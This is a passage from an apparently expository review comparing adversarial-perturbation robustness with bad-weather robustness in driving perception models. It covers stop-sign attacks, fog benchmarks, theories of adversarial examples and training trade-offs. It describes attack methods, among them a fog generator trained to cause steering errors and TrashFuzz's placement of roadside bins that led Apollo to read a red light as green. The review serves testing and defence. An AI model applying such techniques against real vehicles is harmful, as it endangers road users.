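During the approach in clear weather, confidence in the altered sign started at about 0.65, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, recovered to 0.70 and fell again before settling at a high value about 8 metres from the sign. Adding glare made no difference at the stopping distance. However, the glare setting is odd because it places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting the study treats elsewhere as night.

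Fog and a low sun together reduced confidence in the altered sign from 0.40 to 0.02. The researchers don't give the result for an ordinary sign in the same fog, so it's unclear whether the weather made the attack more effective. The nearest comparison is the sign behind the tree, which still scored 0.70, though in thinner fog. An ambulance in front of an ordinary sign reduced confidence to zero even on a clear day.

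Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's weather is simplified and its images are not photorealistic. They also ran two tests with a real car, in which a person partly blocked the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors' confidence scores for the sign were close to zero until the car was inside its stopping distance. This result supports the findings about obstructions, but neither test involved bad weather.

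### Detectors in real weather

In photographs of real weather, fog did the least harm. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. The table shows how much average precision fell relative to clear weather, as a range across the five detectors.

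| Condition | All four categories | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | under 1% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

The first column gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, although the foggy images contain only 23 buses and the night images only 22 trucks. Every detector found buses more accurately in fog than in clear weather, probably because of the particular 23 buses in the sample rather than the fog. The columns for cars and people are more reliable because they are based on hundreds or thousands of examples, and in them the detectors still did much worse at night than in fog.

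Fog may have been so much more harmful in the stop-sign study for several reasons. That test depends on recognising one small object before the car gets close, whereas many of the cars in a street photograph are near the camera, where fog has little effect. The simulator's fog may also have been thicker, but its density is given only as a percentage, not as a visibility in metres that could be compared with real fog. Because the clear and adverse photographs in Mahin and colleagues' study come from different datasets, some of the differences may reflect the streets rather than the weather.

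### Vision-language driving models

Vision-language models can appear resistant to bad weather because they don't always need the image. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added synthetic glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to the images for several sets of driving questions. On questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.8% correctly with clean images and 56.4% with glare. A model can answer many such questions from general knowledge of the rules.

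Glare reduced the same model's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions about what was in the scene, such as how many objects of a certain kind it contained. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. Fog reduced accuracy only to 40.6%, but this fog was an overlay of smoothed noise that didn't vary with distance. The glare was deliberately severe, adding enough light at its centre to turn any pixel white. The comparison therefore doesn't show that real glare is worse than real fog.

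*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) evaluates planned paths instead of answers. The model's average collision rate was 0.29% in clean images and 0.54% in the hardest synthetic darkness. The severity labels did not always match the difficulty, since the average error of the planned path was 0.79 metres in "easy" rain and 0.75 metres in "hard" rain.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can detect when its view is obscured. The researchers took real scenes in fog, rain, sleet, snow and normal weather, and gave models the camera image together with pictures made from lidar (a laser distance sensor) and radar data. The questions asked whether a given sensor could see an object fully, partly or not at all, which sensor had the best view, or whether the sensors agreed. Across these questions, GPT-5 scored 41.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.7%. Gemini's score may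 be inflated, because the researchers used the same model to refine the questions and visibility labels before people checked them.

GPT-5 answered 39.6% of the single-sensor questions correctly in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 48.2% in snow, so bad weather was not clearly the cause of these low scores. The model seems to judge visibility poorly in any weather.

Yet when asked what the car should do, most of the models chose a cautious action more than 90% of the time. GPT-5 did so 92.2% of the time but identified the main risk in only 53.3% of cases. Yan and colleagues interpret this as models knowing that they should be careful without understanding what is dangerous. But if the cautious answer is nearly always correct, a model could also score above 90% by choosing it every time, without looking at the image.

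## Whether adversarial errors and weather errors have the same cause

Fog changes an image far more than the usual perturbation budget allows, but an adversarial test could still be informative about fog if small computed changes and bad weather exposed the same weakness in the network. Training against one should then also help with the other. The best-known argument for a common cause and some of the clearest evidence against it both come from research published in 2019.

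### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compare two ways of probing a network's error set, the inputs it gets wrong. Adding random noise to an image many times and counting the mistakes measures how much of the surrounding space the error set fills. An adversarial attack instead searches for the error closest to the image. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error determine each other.

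Suppose the classifier is correct as long as the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and this sum is s for some clean image. The most efficient way to lower the sum is to subtract from each input an amount proportional to its weight. A change of length d then lowers the sum by d × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. The nearest error is therefore at a distance d = s / ‖w‖.

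Now add an independent random number to every input, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The total changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ × ‖w‖, and it falls below zero with probability

error rate = Φ(−s / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−d / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than z. Solving for d gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate).

Ford and colleagues work through a case where the noise has σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. The typical length of the noise is σ × √n for n inputs, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A 1% error rate among noisy images 5.54 away therefore implies an error about 24 times closer. With three inputs, the typical noisy image would be 0.17 away, which is closer than the nearest error at 0.23.

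The gap widens with the number of inputs because random changes mostly cancel in the total, as in the linear predictor described earlier, whereas an optimiser makes every change shift the total in the same direction.

By this formula, the error rate in this noise would have to fall to Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million, for the nearest error to be at a distance of 0.5, the Euclidean perturbation limit that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

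Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When they searched for any wrong label, PGD found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle".

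They also use a theorem that holds for an error set of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy images are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, errors are farthest away when the boundary of the error set is flat. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy images, though, not from the clean image that an attacker usually starts with.

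Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial errors and errors in noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Their case is good for random noise. It also means that new defences can be easily checked by measuring whether they improve accuracy in noise. Several published defences had merely hidden the gradients from attackers, and none of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in noise.

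There is at least one exception. In noise with σ = 0.3, the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations was 78.2% accurate, while an ordinary network was 96.9% accurate. Ford and colleagues explain that the network trained against perturbations had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. A threshold removes any change too small to cross it, but a larger random change can turn a black pixel white.

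The step from noise to fog is much harder to justify, because the derivation requires a change that is random and independent in every number, and fog moves all the pixels towards the airlight together. A dark surface 50 metres away in the fog of the previous section brightens by 0.38. If all 3,072 numbers in a small image changed by that much, the change would have a length of 21. An error in such fog would imply only that some error lies within 21 of the clear image, which does not help predict whether one lies within 0.5. Nor do errors close to an image imply errors in fog. The linear predictor with balanced positive and negative weights has errors very close to its images, yet the light that uniform fog adds does not change its output.

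### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). As Kindermans and Staats summarise it in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), typical image datasets contain features that people cannot perceive but that help predict the label, so networks learn to use them. Such a feature is "non-robust" if a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates.

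The main evidence comes from a training experiment. A photograph of a dog is perturbed until a network labels it "cat", then stored with that label. The same is done for a whole dataset, so nearly every label looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classifies unperturbed photographs correctly much of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about cats, in a form that people don't notice.

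Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found such information directly. They removed everything but the finest detail from ImageNet photographs, leaving pictures that looked almost blank. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still reached more than 50% accuracy across 1,000 categories. Other networks exceeded 30% on pictures blurred into simple blobs of colour.

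On this view, weather errors and adversarial errors could share a very general cause, the network's reliance on cues that can be disturbed. Yin and colleagues describe an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the position of one extra pixel reveals the correct digit. A network trained on it does well until someone removes the pixel. Anything that disturbs the cue will cause errors, with or without an attacker. Real photographs have many cues like this, including local texture, and rain or a dirty lens can disturb them just as an optimiser can.

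But an engineer learns little from a cause this general. A network may depend on one cue that faint pixel changes destroy and another that fog destroys. Training it to ignore the first cue could make it depend more on the second.

### Errors outside the range of real images

Kindermans and Staats asked whether adversarial images could occur at all. The images a given process can produce form its data manifold. Nobody can say exactly where the manifold ends for photographs, because every lens and compression method leaves its own traces. Kindermans and Staats therefore built an artificial task, deciding whether a drawn curve crosses itself, in which they controlled the process that generated the images.

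A short list of numbers determines each curve, and a program turns the curve into a 60 × 60 picture and computes the correct label. After training on 66 million pictures, the network was 98.75% accurate. Kindermans and Staats then used PGD to change the pixels by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.15, which is very hard to spot, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. They also used PGD to change only the numbers that define the curve, so that every result was a genuine picture of a curve. Under this attack, accuracy stayed at or above 94.8% at all nine attack sizes they tried.

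The attack on the curves thus produced an error rate of about 5% instead of 87%, though the comparison is loose because the two attacks measure size on different scales. Many of the remaining errors were on curves that people would also find difficult, such as one that almost touches itself. Training with random pixel noise had a similar effect, because the training data then included slightly noisy pictures.

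If driving images behave the same way, most PGD errors are on images that no camera would record in any weather, which would be a strong reason not to expect those errors on the road. However, fog can also take a network outside its *training* data if all the training images were of clear days. The network would then have been trained on neither kind of image, so it may well fail on both. That does not make the two failures alike, and the images of curves can't be used to test whether they are, because they contain no weather.

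### Overlapping features inside the network

More recent explanations concern how a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

Suppose a "pedestrian" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph might fully activate two of the 50, which adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the pedestrian reading. The network can learn to subtract that much. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.2 each adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as a real pedestrian would.

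In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial errors in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They found signs that adversarial training also reduces superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but they couldn't control superposition there to test whether it makes the network more vulnerable. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial errors.

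In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) more cautiously show that superposition is enough to produce adversarial errors, but say it is not the only possible cause. In their toy networks, they could calculate the most damaging perturbation using only the overlaps between features. PGD's perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0).

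*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to non-robust features. In the same kind of toy network, adversarial training removed the non-robust features, so the network had fewer features to store and needed less overlap.

There is no obvious reason why weather would activate dozens of unrelated features in just the right combination, so if this account is right, adversarial errors and weather errors probably have different causes. Stevinson and colleagues found some evidence for this by narrowing one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier in stages, which forces features to overlap more. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, on 15 synthetic corruptions and under PGD with a budget of 2/255.

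| Width of the layer, relative to the number of categories | Unaltered images | Synthetic corruptions | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell by 27 points, roughly in line with the drop on unaltered images, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The two kinds of error clearly did not change together in this test. But accuracy under PGD was already so low that it could not have fallen much, so a network with some initial resistance to PGD would make the test more convincing.

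### Does adversarial training help in bad weather?

Whatever the cause of the errors, a network can be trained against adversarial perturbations and then tested on other image changes. Ford et al. and Yin et al. both ran such tests on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry et al. The table gives Yin et al.'s results, averaged over five severities of each corruption. The "noise" column is for a network trained on images with random noise.

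| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% |

Adversarial training greatly helped with noise and some kinds of blur, but it made the network worse in fog and at low contrast. The losses were largest at the highest severity, where Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under contrast changes and from 76.58% to 44.17% in fog. The adversarially trained network was about nine points less accurate on unaltered images, so general inaccuracy explains only a small part of these losses. Croce and colleagues' later test in heavy synthetic fog, described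 earlier, had a similar result.

The fog result is firmer than the contrast result because it depends less on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The two groups' ordinary networks averaged 90.4% and 90.0% accuracy in fog, but 92.2% and 82.3% on contrast. Adversarial training therefore lowered contrast accuracy by 15 points relative to the first network and only 5 relative to the second.

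Whether adversarial training improves average performance on corrupted images depends on how the average is calculated. It raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but the adversarially trained network was 8% worse than an ordinary one by mean corruption error, another common score. This score divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's, then averages the ratios. In fog, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, and a few ratios that large outweigh modest improvements on many other corruptions.

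### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues tried to explain the pattern using spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. In a low-frequency wave, the brightness changes gradually across the picture, as in a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. In a high-frequency wave, it changes from one pixel to the next.

Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while photographs consist mostly of low ones, so noise has a larger share of high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues propose that training on noise or adversarial perturbations teaches a network to ignore fine, high-frequency detail and rely on broad, low-frequency patterns. The network then performs better on noisy images, where mostly the detail is damaged, but worse in fog, which damages the broad patterns.

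Several tests support this. When waves of a fixed strength were added to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more resistant to high frequencies and somewhat less resistant to the very lowest. With noise confined to those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

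They also produced the trade-off without adversarial training, by putting a filter in front of an ImageNet network. A filter that removed fine detail lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 40.3%. One that removed the broadest patterns raised it to 64.6%, though it slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the second filter lowered accuracy by only 2 points in fog, compared with 14 in shot noise.

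The account failed a direct test. If fog is difficult because it changes low frequencies, training on similar changes should help. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise that matches the strength of synthetic fog at each frequency, and trained a network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 74.29% to 46.26% in the heaviest fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest. The researchers suggest that low frequencies are a special case because photographs contain so much of their information there that a network can't simply learn to ignore them.

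The arithmetic of contrast suggests another reason. Lowering the contrast shrinks each pixel's difference from the average brightness to some fraction c. The change to the image is

−(1 − c) × (pixel value − average brightness),

which is a faint negative of the picture itself. It contains the same mix of frequencies as the picture, and that mix is mostly low. Contrast loss therefore counts as a low-frequency change, although it fades fine detail in exactly the same proportion as everything else. Fog noise has the right frequencies but doesn't fade anything. It adds random light and dark patches to a picture that keeps its full contrast.

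This could also explain why adversarial training hurts performance in fog. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken a pale object by 8 brightness steps and brighten a dark background by 8, which erases any difference of up to 16 steps. Adversarial training therefore discourages a network from relying on differences that small. In fog that lets through 15% of the light, an object 100 steps brighter than its background appears only 15 steps brighter, so the network would have learned to ignore that difference.

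That is a conjecture, but one of Yin and colleagues' results fits it better than it fits the frequency account. Brightening a whole picture is about as low-frequency as a change can be, and it leaves most differences between pixels intact. The adversarially trained network scored 87.1% on brightened images, almost the same as its 87.3% on unaltered ones.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still lists the frequency account alongside explanations based on whether a network relies more on texture or on shape, and notes that large evaluations have contradicted several assumptions of this type.

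Good results on synthetic changes may not carry over to real ones. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including test sets of new, unaltered photographs from other sources. They found that models made resistant to synthetic changes, including adversarial perturbations, were often little or no better at handling these natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but still left most of the accuracy gap between the original test set and the shifted ones.

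### Large pretrained models

All of these experiments used networks that are small or old by current standards. Today's vision-language models usually take their image encoder from a model trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, and this increase in scale might have removed the trade-off.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) provides data to check this. The researchers put different image encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and had it caption photographs with synthetic corruptions. One encoder was CLIP, which is widely used and had ordinary training. Another, FARE, is CLIP with further training against adversarial perturbations. AdvXL-G was trained against them from the start, on web-scale data. The table shows how much of its caption score each version lost between the mildest and the most severe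 corruption setting.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 56.7% |
| Contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Snow | 13.6% | 50.2% | 25.4% |
| Brightness | 3.9% | 19.9% | 7.2% |
| Defocus blur | 26.6% | 61.4% | 45.9% |
| Random noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 27.9% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 2.2% |

The trade-off persists, and in some respects it is worse than in 2019. Both encoders trained against perturbations lost several times as much accuracy as CLIP in fog, and nearly all of it at low contrast. They also did worse than CLIP on defocus blur, which adversarial training had barely affected in the older experiments. FARE lost more than CLIP in random noise too, and JPEG compression was the only corruption that both encoders clearly handled better than CLIP.

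Comparing CLIP with FARE is more informative, because FARE started out as CLIP, whereas AdvXL-G also differs in size and training data. AdvXL-G's smaller losses suggest that adversarial training does less damage in fog and snow when done at very large scale, but the scale made no difference for contrast.

Malik and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion because they compare AdvXL-G only with other encoders trained to resist perturbations, which it beats on most corruptions. In fog, however, its performance fell by almost four times as much as CLIP's.

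When the model answered questions about the pictures instead of describing them, the differences were smaller but in the same direction. On one standard set of questions, fog reduced performance by 7.8% with CLIP, 21.0% with FARE and 24.7% with AdvXL-G. Some of these questions can probably be answered without a clear view, like the driving-theory questions in the previous section. The fog was synthetic in both tasks, and the percentages exclude any loss at the mildest setting.

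Large-scale training without perturbations produces the opposite combination. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of visible change, including synthetic corruptions, coloured masks and drawings of the same objects. They call these changes adversarial but did not compute them from the networks' gradients. The largest model in DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained on unlabelled pictures, did best. The changes made it misclassify only 10.3% of the images it had otherwise classified correctly.

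*Beyond Classification* (2025) found that a small DINOv2 model withstood blur and JPEG compression very well but failed badly under a basic PGD attack. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that training without labels makes image encoders more resistant to corruptions, but that the method behind the original DINO did not make classifiers any harder to attack.

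So a model that withstands ordinary image damage can fail under attack, and resistance to attacks doesn't prevent failure in fog. This is hard to explain with a single cause, unless it is as general as "the network relies on cues that don't always hold".

Adversarial training has other benefits. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that training CLIP and DINO models against perturbations made their measures of image similarity match human judgments more closely. One would expect this if the training removes features that people can't see. But a closer match on clear pictures evidently doesn't ensure good performance in fog.

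The trade-off is not mathematically necessary either. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a classifier that can use a reliable feature, such as a bird's shape, or a misleading one, such as the water behind it. The classifier is trained on data in which the two features usually agree, then tested on data in which they often don't. Training on perturbed data can increase its reliance on the background, as earlier work had found. But when the perturbations are limited by their maximum change, such training can reduce that reliance if the background is only moderately misleading or the bird's shape is easy enough to recognise. The paper's experiments use artificial data, so they don't show which case applies to a camera network in fog.

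### Training on a wider range of changes

The practical way to address the trade-off is to train on many kinds of image change at once. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of image transformations during training. Its designers had tuned the mixture for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

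AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, the exception being coarse pixelation. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.1%, compared with 81.0% for adversarial training. AutoAugment also improved accuracy on the two corruptions where adversarial training had reduced it, from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. Results on ImageNet were similar, with accuracy on fog rising from 57.2% to 65.3%.

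For an engineer concerned with weather, this is a better starting point than adversarial training, and it doesn't require attacking the network during training. Yin and colleagues warn that it is not a complete solution, because the AutoAugment network was less resistant than the ordinary one at some frequencies. They expect every training method to introduce its own weaknesses.

Training on a variety of corruptions does not always improve accuracy much on a new one. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on a dozen kinds of corruption, all those available to them except one, and then tested the networks on the one left out. This raised accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 90.2%, but on fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

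Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found equally narrow gains in a more recent type of classifier. Despite the title, they trained on blur and random noise, not on optimised perturbations. Training on heavily blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones, and training on noise made almost no difference on blurred ones. If resistance doesn't carry over even between two simple synthetic corruptions, a network's score under PGD is a poor substitute for testing it in the weather it will operate in.

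## Searching for the weather and lighting that cause errors

Waiting for every kind of weather is slow, and a tester who tries conditions at random may miss the combinations that matter. Some researchers therefore keep the optimiser but change what it may vary. Instead of adjusting pixels, it adjusts a description of the scene, such as the density of the fog or the height of the sun, and a program draws the resulting image:

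maximise over c in C: L(θ, G(x, c), y).

Here c is the list of conditions, C is the range the tester allows, and G is the program that redraws image x under those conditions. If G only adds c to the pixels and C is a perturbation budget, this is the ordinary adversarial attack, as Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) point out in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*.

With the fog equation, c has only two entries, the thickness of the fog and the airlight. A tester could try 50 thicknesses with each of 20 airlights, for 1,000 images per photograph, without needing gradients. The worst case from this search, such as "visibility of 90 metres under a bright sky", is a condition that engineers can look for on a real road. But if G produces fog that could never occur, the errors are no more natural than those found with PGD.

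### A steering network in generated fog

In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) describe two tools from 2018, DeepTest and DeepRoad, that tested steering networks on images with synthetic weather. DeepTest used fog and rain made in Photoshop, which takes too much manual work for large-scale testing. DeepRoad added weather automatically with a generative network (one that outputs images), but did not explicitly aim to cause steering errors.

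Machiraju and Balasubramanian added that aim. For every clear image x, they wanted a foggy version φ(x) such that

|f(φ(x)) − f(x)| ≥ τ,

where f is the steering network's output and τ is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The comparison needs no labels, because a person would steer the same way in both images. One of the two networks they tested, AutoPilot, had a typical error of about 0.21 radians on ordinary test images, so a shift of 0.5 is well outside its usual range. (These are angles of the steering wheel. The car's front wheels turn much less.)

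They made the fog as follows.

1. They collected about 3,700 clear driving images and about 3,700 photographs of real fog in and around Zurich, and shrank them all to 128 × 128 pixels. The two sets show different streets.
2. They trained one network to turn clear images into foggy ones and another to do the reverse. Two more networks learned to distinguish generated images from real photographs, and the first two learned to make this difficult.
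3. They required an image converted to fog and back to come out almost unchanged, which discourages the generator from drawing a different street.
4. They added a term that rewards steering errors, so that the total loss was 0.8 × (image loss) + 0.2 × (τ − |f(φ(x)) − f(x)|).

The first three steps are an existing method called CycleGAN. The last one turns it into an attack.

To measure the effect of the steering term, they trained the generator with and without it and compared each steering network's outputs for the two kinds of fog. The outputs differed by an average of 1.09 radians for AutoPilot and 0.76 for Comma AI. The standard deviations were 0.9 and 0.7, so the effect varied greatly from image to image.

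τ is a constant in the formula, so it has no effect on the slopes, and training keeps pushing the steering angle away even after it has passed the target. That fits the large average shifts. But Machiraju and Balasubramanian also report that the images deteriorated badly with τ = 0 and not with τ = 0.5. Under this formula, τ couldn't cause that difference, so either their program did something the formula leaves out, or the training runs differed by chance.

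Retraining the steering networks on generated fog reduced the average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for Comma AI. The test fog came from the same method as the training fog, which makes the reduction less impressive. A harder test would optimise new fog against the retrained networks, as adversarial training does at every step. The steering results also include no images of real fog.

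### Could that fog occur?

Machiraju and Balasubramanian asked ten people to judge the fog without seeing the clear originals. On average, 48% found it real enough compared with the Zurich photographs. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many accepted the real photographs. In a second comparison, 43% preferred the quality of the fog made with the steering term over the fog made without it. The researchers conclude that the two are comparable in quality, which is reasonable for images this small, but small images also hide many faults.

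A bigger problem is that an image can look real and still contain an adversarial pattern, as a photograph with an 8/255 perturbation does. The generator sets every pixel, so it could draw ordinary fog and put such a pattern on top. The two kinds of fog had a mean squared difference of about 803 for AutoPilot, or typically 28 brightness steps per pixel, which is more than enough room for an 8-step perturbation.

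A tester could check whether the fog itself causes the steering error by finding the thickness and airlight that best reproduce each generated image, redrawing the fog from the equation, and running the steering network again. If the error disappeared, its cause was the pattern in the generated image that the equation could not reproduce. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report no such test, so their results show that a generator can produce images that resemble fog and cause steering errors, but not that fog makes the network turn the steering wheel by a radian.

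### Learned models with a few adjustable numbers

Robey and colleagues restrict the optimiser much more. They first train G, which they call a model of natural variation, to imitate a condition. They then freeze G and let the optimiser vary only a short list of numbers, two for small images and eight for larger ones. Training G to imitate snow, for example, requires a set of sunny images and a set of snowy ones, which can show different scenes. G separates what is in an image from the conditions in which it appears, and the short list controls the conditions. With only eight numbers to vary, the optimiser can't set each pixel independently, although G may still add flaws of its own to every image it generates.

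They used G to train classifiers in three ways. The first drew several random lists for each batch of images and kept the most damaging one. The second followed the gradient to find a damaging list, as PGD does, and the third trained on random lists without looking for the worst. The two random methods generally produced more robust classifiers than the gradient method. For pixel perturbations, the gradient method works better, probably because there are so many more values to adjust. Ten random draws may come fairly close to the worst combination of eight numbers, but not to the worst combination of 3,072 pixel values.

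The researchers trained G on levels 0 and 2 of CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images with weather graded from 0 to 5, and tested at level 5, the heaviest.

| Condition at level 5 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on pixels | Training with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The networks in the first two columns had also trained on labelled images from level 2, so they had more labelled weather images than those in the third. The same photograph appears at every level of snow, so the snow must be computer-generated. The gain is therefore in transfer from mild simulated weather to stronger simulated weather.

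Results on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C were less consistent. Training with G raised accuracy in fog from 8.7% to 24.6%, but AugMix, which mixes random image transformations, reached 29.1%. The reported AugMix scores for snow, contrast and brightness are between 0.56% and 1.10%, below the 2% expected from guessing among the 50 categories, so something probably went wrong in those runs.

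To check how much G's quality matters, Robey and colleagues saved eight versions of one model after 10 to 4,000 training steps. The first generated random noise and gave the classifier no benefit. Later versions generated better images and produced more robust classifiers. This is indirect evidence of realism at best, and the researchers acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

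Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, offer a more exact check. Their method needs pairs of images that show the same scene before and after a real change. For lighting, they used a dataset of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. Their generator g takes a photograph x and a list of numbers z, and the allowed images are

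S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

They then compare this set with real photographs that the generator has not seen. The set should contain a close match for each real change (the necessary subset property), and real changes should have a high probability under the model (sufficient likelihood). For lighting, the closest match had an error of 0.006, and random samples had an average error of 0.049. If these are mean squared differences on a scale from 0 to 1, the closest match still differs from the real photograph by about 20 brightness steps per pixel, more than twice the usual adversarial budget.

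The first property requires the set to contain the real changes but also allows anything else, so the set of all images would satisfy it. The second property partly fixes this, because a model that assigns most of its probability to impossible images has little left for real ones. But an optimiser searches for the single worst image in the set, so a few impossible images are enough to make its result misleading.

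Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify the material at each pixel. Under the worst lighting in the learned set, adversarial training with that set reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. On real photographs under varied lighting, adversarial training was less accurate, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%. Training on the real photographs is therefore the better choice for an engineer who expects ordinary changes in lighting.

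### Bins, benches and traffic lights

Written rules can also define what is realistic. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) use them this way in *Natural Adversaries*, presented at a software-testing conference in May 2026. Their tool, TrashFuzz, moves ordinary roadside objects such as rubbish bins, benches, trees and hydrants in a driving simulator to find arrangements that make a car break traffic laws. The car runs Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system.

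Four values describe each object: its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the side, its rotation and its type. The search has to find arrangements that satisfy 12 placement rules, which the researchers took from Singapore's street and tree-planting guidelines and the advice of three waste companies. A large tree, for instance, must stand at least 2.5 metres from a drain. When the researchers placed seven objects at random, only 1.6% of the arrangements satisfied every rule.

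TrashFuzz scores each run by how close the car came to breaking a law. A score of zero or less is a violation. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the car's top speed is 90, the score is 10. The tool changes one object at a time, measures the effect on the score, and continues from the change with the largest effect. It doesn't need access to the networks inside Apollo.

Apollo violated 15 of the 24 laws that the simulator could test. In most cases it hesitated or failed to proceed, for example because it mistook a bin for a pedestrian. In one case, a harmless-looking group of bins overloaded the perception system, which then reported a red light as green.

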